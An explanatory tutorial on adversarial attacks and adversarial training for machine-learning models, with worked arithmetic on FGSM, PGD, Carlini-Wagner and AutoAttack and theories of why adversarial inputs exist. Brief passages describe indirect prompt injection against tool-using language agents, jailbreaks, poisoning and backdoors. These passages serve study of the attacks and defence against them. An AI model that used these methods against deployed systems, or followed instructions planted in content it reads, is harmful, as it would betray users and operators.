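# Adversarial training for pretrained foundation models: attacks, defences, and whether they work beyond images

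## What are adversarial attacks, adversarial training and foundation models?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Adversarial training is a defence in which developers alter training data in the same way and train the model to answer correctly anyway. Researchers developed this defence on small image classifiers that each did one job. Foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many jobs, came later, and some are now part of systems that browse the web, run programs or steer robots.

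The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by raising or lowering the original's pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. People cannot tell the two pictures apart. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

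Two groups found the effect independently in 2013, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered photographs until AlexNet, then a leading classifier, labelled every one an ostrich. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (a 2013 paper, cited here by the date of its online copy), showed how malicious PDF files could evade malware detectors.

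Random damage does far less harm. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still got about half of them right. Deliberate changes about one sixteenth as large brought the networks they were aimed at down to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with simple arithmetic. A unit in a network multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight, the sum moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so with ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01 the sum moves by about 10.5. Random shifts mostly cancel out. (This is not the only explanation on offer. Another is that models rely on features of an image that mean nothing to people.)

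### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Whether a model is robust depends on what it is supposed to be robust against. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is not scientific, because either no experiment could refute it or any experiment could.

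An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer, such as "ostrich". Some mistakes don't help the attacker. For example, a malware author wants a detector to classify a malicious file as harmless, and gains nothing when it flags a harmless file as malicious.

The perturbation set is the set of changes the attacker may make, and the budget, written ε, is the maximum size of those changes. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues let the attacker add objects to a file but not remove them, because removal tends to corrupt the file. The budget was the number of keywords the attacker could add. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got malicious files past a linear detector set to falsely flag 0.5% of harmless files.

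For images, researchers usually measure the size of a change with one of two norms. Suppose an image has three pixels, with brightnesses 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker changes them to 0.53, 0.16 and 0.80. The changes are +0.03, −0.04 and 0.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 0.04.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, here √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05.

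An ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 lets the attacker change all three pixels by 0.04, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.04 allows a change of 0.04 to one pixel and none to the others, or about 0.023 to each of the three. The gap widens with the size of the image, because changing all n values by ε gives an ℓ2 distance of ε√n. A budget is therefore meaningful only with its norm. A model that withstands every change within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 also withstands every change within an ℓ2 budget of 0.04, because no pixel can change by more than the ℓ2 distance, but the reverse does not hold.

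Real attackers are not bound by ℓ∞ budgets and can, for example, put stickers on a road sign or rewrite a whole email. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-norm threat model is "highly limited", but they defend robustness within it as a necessary condition. A model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against real attackers too, although passing does not show that it will withstand them. That seems right for images.

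An attacker's knowledge depends mainly on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how its output responds to a small change in each input. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients, and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call the cases in between grey-box.

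Keeping a model's weights secret gives it limited protection. Biggio and colleagues simulated an attacker who had only 100 sample files, a fifth as many as the detector's training set. The attacker labelled the files with the detector's outputs, trained a substitute model on them and crafted files to evade the substitute. These files got past the real detector only slightly less often than files from an attacker with full knowledge. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone testing a defence assume that the attacker knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box ones, but a model that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones.

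### Counting successes

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 unaltered test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then alters each of those 900 images within the budget, and the classifier mislabels 630 of them. It still labels 270 of the original 1,000 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 27%. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is 630 out of 900, or 70%. Including the 100 images that the classifier got wrong from the start makes it 730 out of 1,000, or 73%. Papers differ on whether they include such images, so comparing two rates requires checking the denominator of each.

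There is a more serious difficulty with robust accuracy. What one would like to know is the worst case, which Carlini and colleagues write as the expected value of

max L(f(x′), y),

where the maximum runs over all altered inputs x′ within distance ε of the original x, y is the right answer, f is the model and L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. For most networks nobody can compute that maximum exactly. Researchers run the strongest attacks they have and report what survives. A better attack can lower the figure later, and nothing can raise it except a change to the model or the threat model.

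Ordinary testing can't replace adversarial testing because it can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for that input may find it immediately.

Attack success rates from different threat models cannot be compared. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of a printed patch that makes a robot do its task badly and a hidden trigger that makes it do what the attacker chose. The success rates of these two attacks measure different risks.

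### Attacks in use and attacks on training

The attacks described so far change the input to a finished model and leave its weights alone. Vassilev and colleagues separate these from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training to make the model faulty, for instance by planting doctored examples in the data. A backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker plants a pattern during training, then includes it in an input to the finished model to trigger the fault.

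*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) instead sorts attacks by whether they run from data to model or from model to data, which puts poisoning in the same class as jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse). For adversarial training, it matters more whether an attack comes during or after training. A developer can hope to prepare a model in advance for a jailbreak, which leaves the weights unchanged, but poisoning corrupts the training meant to prepare it.

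Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks it may face in use. During training, a program searches for a permitted alteration to the input that raises the model's loss, keeps the correct label, and adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the altered input. In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a digit classifier's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. They measured this with the same one-step attack used in training, so the result shows little about how the classifier would have fared against a stronger attack. Their training also slightly improved accuracy on clean digits. Later work has mostly found the opposite, and Vassilev and colleagues list lower clean accuracy and heavy computation as the usual drawbacks.

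### Foundation models as parts of a system

Vassilev and colleagues define a foundation model as one that developers train on broad data by self-supervised learning and can then adapt to many tasks. Self-supervised learning needs no human labels. The developer typically hides part of each piece of data, such as the next word of a text, and trains the model to predict it. The most common way to adapt the model is fine-tuning, a further, much shorter round of training on data from the new task.

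Many foundation models are, or contain, an encoder, which is a network that turns an input into a vector (a list of perhaps several hundred numbers) called an embedding. A good encoder gives inputs with similar meanings embeddings that are close together, so a fairly simple program can do useful work with the embeddings alone. Adversarial examples break this property, since two pictures that look identical to a person can have embeddings that are far apart.

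Developers build such models into decision-making systems in three main ways.

In a system with a frozen encoder and a small decision network, the encoder turns a camera image x into an embedding z = f(x), and the decision network, called the policy, uses z to choose an action. "Frozen" means that the developer trains only the policy and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, which saves a great deal of data and computing time. Szegedy and colleagues tested something close to this in 2013. They took a network of about a billion parameters that had learned from unlabelled YouTube images, left it unchanged, and trained a small classifier on its last layer to detect cars in pictures. Tiny changes to photographs of cars made the classifier miss the cars.

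This arrangement also makes the distinction between white-box and black-box access less clear. If the encoder is public, an attacker can download it and have the weights and gradients of nearly the whole system, even if the company using it keeps its own small policy secret.

A **language model that calls tools**, usually called an agent, receives a task in words and writes out a request, such as to open a web page or run a command. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Someone other than the user can attack the agent by planting instructions in a web page or email that they control and the agent will read. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the attacker's text as a single sequence of text.

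A vision-language-action model is a single network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and outputs the robot's next movement, so there is no separate policy to inspect. It also has no list of labels, which makes an error harder to define. *Physical AI* distinguishes three attacker goals: making the task fail, causing a dangerous action, and making the robot follow a path the attacker chooses. Each movement changes the next camera image, so one bad step can lead to another even after the attacker has stopped.

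### Three meanings of "transfer"

Papers on robustness use the word "transfer" for three different things, sometimes without saying which.

Attack transfer means that an alteration computed on one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, in half and trained a network on each half. They altered test digits until the first network got every one wrong. The second network misclassified 5.9% of these altered digits, compared with 2.4% of digits altered with random noise of about the same size. When the alterations were roughly 50% larger, its error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the larger size. Attack transfer made Biggio's substitute detector useful, and it is a standard tool for black-box attackers.

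Inherited robustness is the robustness that a system keeps from a pretrained model inside it, without new adversarial training. Its appeal is mainly economic, because the expense of hardening an encoder once might be easy to justify if everyone who built on it benefited. Systems can also inherit weaknesses this way, as the car classifier of 2013 shows.

Finally, a method may transfer to a new domain. Adversarial training was developed on images, where a distance of 0.04 between two pictures has a clear meaning and a change that small does not turn a picture of a panda into a picture of something else. Text has no equally obvious measure of distance, and changing a single word can change the right answer. To use the method on text, a developer has to choose a new perturbation set and find a new way to search it, and each time it is an open question whether the result works well.

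Evidence for one kind of transfer is not evidence for the others. For example, a robot's policy might inherit resistance to pixel changes from its encoder even if adversarial training were useless on text. Attack transfer puts all companies that build on the same public encoder at risk, because an attacker can compute an alteration on the encoder and try it on every product.

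## How are adversarial inputs found?

Most attacks on image models compute how the loss responds to each pixel and adjust the pixels to raise it. Training uses a similar method, but it adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack leaves the weights unchanged. The attacks differ mainly in how long they search and how much of the model the attacker can see.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

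Goodfellow and colleagues made their panda with a single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y)).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The attacker computes it once, then raises by ε every value whose gradient is positive and lowers by ε every value whose gradient is negative. The attacker can ignore the sizes of the gradients because an ℓ∞ budget lets every value move by the full ε regardless of the others, so there is no reason to move any of them less. To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces y with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

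A linear model shows how much the choice of signs matters. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs and weights that are all 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. (A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are this size.) With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, each input can move the score by about 0.00031. If the attacker matches the sign of every change to the sign of its weight, the contributions add up to

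ε‖w‖₁ = (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. If the signs are random, all that typically remains is √3,072 ≈ 55 times a single contribution, or about 0.017.

So the worst change does about 55 times as much damage as a random change of the same size. With n equally weighted inputs, the ratio is √n, regardless of the budget or the size of the weights. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it is about 388. In high dimensions, a model can therefore withstand a huge number of random changes and still be vulnerable in a direction that random changes rarely come close to. Training on random noise runs into the same problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a classifier trained without the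 noise.

For a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error rate of such a model, which distinguished threes from sevens, from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the gradient at x indicates only how the loss changes near x. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, FGSM produced error rates of about 63–69% with budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255. Increasing the budget sixteenfold made the attack hardly more effective, presumably because one long step overshoots.

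### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (The name is confusing, because the attack climbs the loss. It descends the negative of the loss.) It works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget, x⁰ = x + u, where each entry of u lies between −ε and ε.
2. Take a step of size α, which gives z = xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(f(xᵗ), y)).
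3. Project z back to the nearest permitted image, and call the result xᵗ⁺¹.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times. Then restart from a new random point, and keep the most damaging image from all the runs.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, projection means clipping. When ε = 0.031, a pixel that began at 0.500 may range from 0.469 to 0.531, so if a step takes it to 0.539, the program sets it back to 0.531. Under an ℓ2 budget, if the whole change is longer than ε, the program scales it down to length ε.

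Restarts help because the loss can have many local peaks, and a search that only climbs stops at one near its starting point. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) reports that Madry and colleagues, who made PGD the standard attack, ran it from many random points and reached similar peaks. They argued from this that PGD is about as strong as any gradient-based attack can be.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that the result of projected gradient descent (PGD) depends heavily on the step size, and that with most step sizes the loss stops rising after a few iterations. A PGD attack with a thousand steps is therefore not necessarily much stronger than one with fifty.

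### The smallest change: the Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging change within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. In the ℓ2 version, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

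Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score, or logit, for label i. With κ = 0, g is positive as long as some other label scores higher than t, and it drops to zero once t has the highest score. From then on, the attack only has to reduce the size of the change.

The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the search reaches label t but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner look for a good value by binary search, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps each. To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, they write the image as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, which can take any value. They also start from several random points near the original image, for the same reason as in PGD.

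The attack also has versions for other norms. To change as few pixels as possible, the attacker runs the ℓ2 attack, freezes the pixels that mattered least, and repeats until the attack fails. For the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker penalises only changes above a threshold and keeps lowering that threshold.

All this takes far more computation than FGSM, but it finds very small changes. In one extreme case on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner fooled the Inception v3 classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. They also tested their attacks against defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but theirs succeeded on 100% of images.

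### Four attacks at once: AutoAttack

A researcher who chooses PGD's settings badly will overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers don't have to choose settings. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

- APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size and cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The step starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the program halves it and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled.
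- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, aiming at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, also for nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy can fail when a model is very confident. Suppose the three highest logits are 10, 8 and 3, and the first belongs to the right answer. If a developer multiplies all logits by 1,000, the model gives exactly the same answers, but its confidence rounds to 100% and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. PGD then has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is

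−(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the logit of the right answer and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example it is −2/7 both before and after the multiplication. (The targeted version has a slightly different denominator.) The difference can be large in practice. One CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 81.3% still got 79.7% of images right under APGD-CE, but only 41.2% under APGD-DLR.

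Another classifier shows why it helps to combine attacks that work differently. FAB found no adversarial inputs, so the classifier's accuracy stayed at 79.3%. APGD-CE reduced it to 40.0%, APGD-DLR to 32.3% and Square Attack to 20.4%. The four together reduced it to 18.5%, because they succeeded on partly different images. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

### Attacks without gradients

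An attacker who can only send inputs and read scores could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and seeing how the score changes. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this takes about 3,072 queries for every step of the attack, so practical methods try to use fewer. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) lists several. One, based on bandit optimisation, reduces the number of queries by using regularities in the gradient across the data and from one step to the next. Another, HopSkipJump, works even when the model returns only a label. The attacker uses binary search to find a point on the boundary between two labels, estimates the boundary's orientation from further queries, moves the point, and searches again.

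Square Attack does not estimate the gradient, yet it is sometimes stronger than attacks with full access to the model. On MNIST's handwritten digits, it was usually the most damaging of the four attacks in Croce and Hein's tests. An attacker who has the gradients can always ignore them, so a result like this means that the gradient attacks were failing, not that access to the weights is useless.

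Attacks computed on a substitute model and then transferred to the target, as in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiments, need fewer queries to the target. A change that only just fools the substitute may not fool the target, but a larger κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack makes the search continue until label t wins by a wide margin. Carlini and Wagner used such high-confidence examples, computed on an undefended network, to fool a network defended by distillation.

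Attack transfer also exposed a weakness in Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier. It misclassified 19.6% of FGSM examples computed on an ordinary classifier, but only 17.9% of those computed with its own gradients. An attacker who has the model's own gradients should do at least as well as one who has only another model's. The training had probably weakened the one-step attack without making the model as robust as the 17.9% error rate suggests.

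### Universal perturbations, patches and physical objects

The attacks so far compute a new change for every image. A universal perturbation is one change that works on many images. The attacker looks for the δ within the budget that maximises

E[L(f(x + δ), y)],

the average loss over a large set of images. In practice this is PGD with one alteration: at each step, the program averages the gradients over a batch of images before it moves. The search costs more, but the attacker does it once and can then add δ to new images without any computation.

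A patch attack limits the area of the image that the attacker can change, instead of the size of each change. The attacker may set the pixels in a small region to any values but may not alter the rest of the image. The patch can be visible, like a sticker on a road sign.

Physical objects add a further difficulty, because the attacker does not control the camera. A pattern computed for one exact view may stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. The attacker therefore optimises over many views at once and maximises

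E[L(f(T(x′)), y)],

where T is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of scale or a change of brightness. At each step, the program draws a number of transformations, computes the gradient through each and moves along the average. This is called expectation over transformation. Croce and Hein borrow the technique for models that add randomness to their own computations, where they average 20 gradients at each point.

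### Why do such inputs exist?

Goodfellow and colleagues' answer was that networks behave too much like the linear model above. Carlini and Wagner found decent evidence for this. When they moved in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, the logit of the wrong label rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two images do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that there are more bends in the FGSM direction than in random directions. These findings are compatible, since a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. Together they rule out the strict version of the linear account but not the approximate one.

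Input dimension also seems to matter. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested this on image collections built to isolate the effect of resolution. In one collection, as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels across, the average squared change per pixel needed for an untargeted attack fell about fifteenfold. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total ℓ2 distance rose by about 60%. Whether larger images are more vulnerable therefore depends on how the change is measured. The paper leaves open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks.

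Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that a network gives weight to patterns people can't see because those patterns are useful. Neither linearity nor dimension explains why a network does this. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the right answer, so that E[y · f(x)] > 0 with labels y of +1 or −1. They call it robust if the correlation stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each x. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn useful features that aren't robust along with those that are.

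In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers altered every CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it a wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled a cat. They trained a new classifier on only these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on normal images with normal labels. It scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were chosen at random. If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, it should have scored no better than chance, which is 10%.

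The alterations might have added faint traces of the features that people do use, which could explain the first result. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which every class had one fixed wrong label, so that all dogs were labelled as cats, for example. The visible features now consistently matched the wrong label, so a classifier that relied on them would do badly on the test. The new classifier still scored 43.7%, which is more convincing evidence than the first score.

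This account also explains why attacks transfer between models, since models trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. Consistent with this, transferred attacks most often fooled the network designs that had learned most from the mislabelled data.

Not all attacks exploit fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separates those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. The researchers train four more copies of a network from different random starts. An altered image that also changes the copies' outputs probably uses features of the data, while one that barely affects them is classed as a bug. Bugs were common at very small budgets, but attacks with larger budgets mostly used features. Bugs are also easily undone by simple image changes. Flipping, cropping, rotating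 or recolouring restored the correct label for about 86% of images made specifically not to transfer, compared with under 5% of ordinary PGD images.

Crawford and colleagues also weaken another of the 2019 results. Ilyas and colleagues had filtered the training images to keep mainly robust features, and reported that ordinary training on them gave a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the filtered images still contained fragile features, so filtering the data once evidently cannot replace adversarial training.

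Schmidt and colleagues proposed in 2018 that models are vulnerable to adversarial examples partly because they have too little training data. In a simplified task, where a model separates two bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions, a single example can be enough to do this accurately, but the number needed to do it robustly grows roughly with √d. Results on real images are consistent with this. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's comparison used additional training data and had 59.5% robust accuracy, compared with 44.0% for Madry and colleagues' original model, although the comparison did not hold everything else fixed. The mislabelling experiment is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are mere accidents of a finite sample, but it is compatible with Schmidt's claim, since a model may well need more data to learn robust features than fragile ones.

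The most recent explanation looks inside the network. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which they can do only if the features' directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length one, then reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ).

The sum is interference from the other features. It normally stays small because few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features, with signs chosen so that their interference adds up. For example, fifty features that each overlap with the target by 0.1 and are each activated by 0.1 together add 0.5 to the target's activation. These small effects add up inside the network in the same way as small changes to the 3,072 inputs.

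Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small artificial networks. PGD found changes very close to those the theory predicts, with a cosine similarity of 0.92–0.97. The networks were linear and the predicted direction is essentially the gradient that PGD follows, so this match is weaker evidence than it appears. In a better test, they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, so that no features had to overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Attack transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features similarly.

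The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues reduced the last layer of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, to two dimensions for ten classes. The overlaps between classes had a correlation of 0.89 with how attacks shifted the scores of the other classes. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Overlap between classes therefore can't be the main reason those attacks work, but overlap between features in earlier layers might be.

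Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their small networks, adversarial training reduced superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they showed only the first effect, and only indirectly. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break ResNet18's activations into separate features, and it did this more accurately for more robust versions of the model. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but nobody has yet changed the amount of superposition in a real classifier and measured the effect on robustness. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the evidence from trained networks relies on proxies. Stevinson and colleagues claim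 that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary, and they expect the main weakness to vary with the model and the attack.

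## How does adversarial training work, and what does it require?

Adversarial training runs an attack during training. Each update changes the model's weights, so the attack has to search for new alterations to the images in every batch.

### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss, E[L(θ, x, y)]. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker can cause:

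min_θ E[max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where δ ranges over the perturbation set. Finding the worst δ is the inner maximisation, and finding the weights is the outer minimisation. Attacks such as FGSM and PGD are different ways to approximate the inner maximum.

If a model brought this average close to zero, almost no permitted alteration could fool it, provided the average is computed from the true maximum losses. PGD can underestimate those losses.

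### Why training can use the gradient at the worst input

To lower the worst-case loss by gradient descent, the program needs the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. The difficulty is that the worst alteration depends on the weights and moves when they change. Danskin's theorem (1967) gives conditions under which the program can ignore this. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image. If the loss is smooth in θ and a single alteration δ* attains the maximum, then

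∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

So the program can find the worst image, hold it fixed and train on it as if it were ordinary data.

This is because a small change in the weights moves δ* only slightly. If a pixel's worst value lies inside its permitted range, the loss is flat with respect to that pixel, so moving it a little makes almost no difference. If the worst value lies at the edge of the range and the loss is still rising there, the pixel stays at the edge. In both cases, only the direct effect of the weights on the loss remains.

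Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Common components such as ReLU units, which output zero for every negative input, create kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because training practically never lands exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGD may stop at a local peak. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020) notes that the theorem yields the gradient when the inner problem is strongly concave, which implies a single peak, and that attacks on neural networks don't have this property. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local peak is still the worst point in some smaller region, so training on it makes progress against attacks in that region. This seems reasonable as long as the search finds a harmful perturbation. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a small example in which a search that stops at the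 wrong point produces a gradient of zero, so training cannot change the parameters.

Several alterations can also tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues claimed that the gradient at any one of them still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, found a counterexample. A simple case shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model has two weights, both now at zero, and two alterations that cause losses of

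1 + 2θ₁ + θ₂ and 1 − 2θ₁ + θ₂.

Both losses start at 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the first alteration moves the weights to (−0.2, −0.1). This lowers the first loss to 0.5 but raises the second, and so the worst-case loss, to 1.3. Lowering only θ₂ by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, the best direction depends on all the tied alterations.

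Ilyas and colleagues state a version of the theorem that allows ties but requires the loss to be convex in the weights, and a deep network's loss is not. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that training converges if each search gets close enough to a maximum, but the proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave throughout each image's budget.

The method works better in practice than theory can explain. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily. Latorre and colleagues designed an alternative that combines several adversarial examples. It improved robustness faster early in training, but standard PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (which rescales a network's internal values). The researchers say current theory cannot explain why.

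### The training loop and its cost

With PGD as the attack, one pass of the loop looks like this:

1. Draw a batch of images x with their correct labels y.
2. Run k steps of PGD from a random start, without changing the weights, to find an alteration δ for each image.
3. Compute the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the weights, still using the original labels y.
4. Update the weights, discard δ and draw the next batch.

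Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. With k attack steps per update, an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes about k + 1 times as much computation as usual. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, with a budget of 8 levels out of 255, so a training run that normally takes 12 hours would take about four days. On MNIST they used 40 steps, which takes about 41 times the usual computation. They saw no benefit in restarting the search within a batch, because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch.

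The network may also need to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. A boundary that keeps a box around each image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers of their network ten times wider, which increases the computation in every pass.

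Developers can also include the original images in training. In their early experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the original image and the loss on the altered one. Mądry and colleagues trained on altered images alone.

### Why clean accuracy falls

Since FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear model, such a model makes it possible to see what adversarial training changes. Let the labels be y = +1 or −1, and let the model's margin be m = y(w · x + b), which is positive when the model is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). The attack lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

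log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this for logistic regression, although the formula they printed is correct only for y = +1. The extra term resembles weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, but it is inside the loss, so unlike weight decay it fades once the model has a comfortable margin. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, while an ℓ1 weight penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with an error rate above 5% on the training data.

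Suppose the model has 1,001 features. One strong feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Each of the other 1,000 features is weak, averaging +0.02 or −0.02 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The noise is independent across features. The budget is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

A single weak feature indicates the right class only 54% of the time, while the strong feature does so 95.2% of the time. But averaging 1,000 weak features reduces the noise to about 0.0063 and leaves the mean at 0.02, so the average is right 99.9% of the time. Under attack, the strong feature's mean falls from 1 to 0.969, which hardly affects its accuracy. Each weak feature's mean falls from 0.02 to −0.011, so the weak features indicate the wrong class on average.

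| Features the model uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| Weak features only, equally weighted | 99.9% | 3.6% |
| All features, weighted for the best clean accuracy | 99.98% | 20.1% |

A weight of size v on a weak feature adds 0.02v to the average margin on clean data. An attack subtracts 0.031v, leaving a net loss of 0.011v, and the weight also adds noise. Both effects raise the expected worst-case loss, so this loss is lowest when the weights on all 1,000 weak features are zero. A model adversarially trained to this minimum therefore doesn't use the weak features, even though they help on clean data, and clean accuracy falls from 99.98% to 95.2%.

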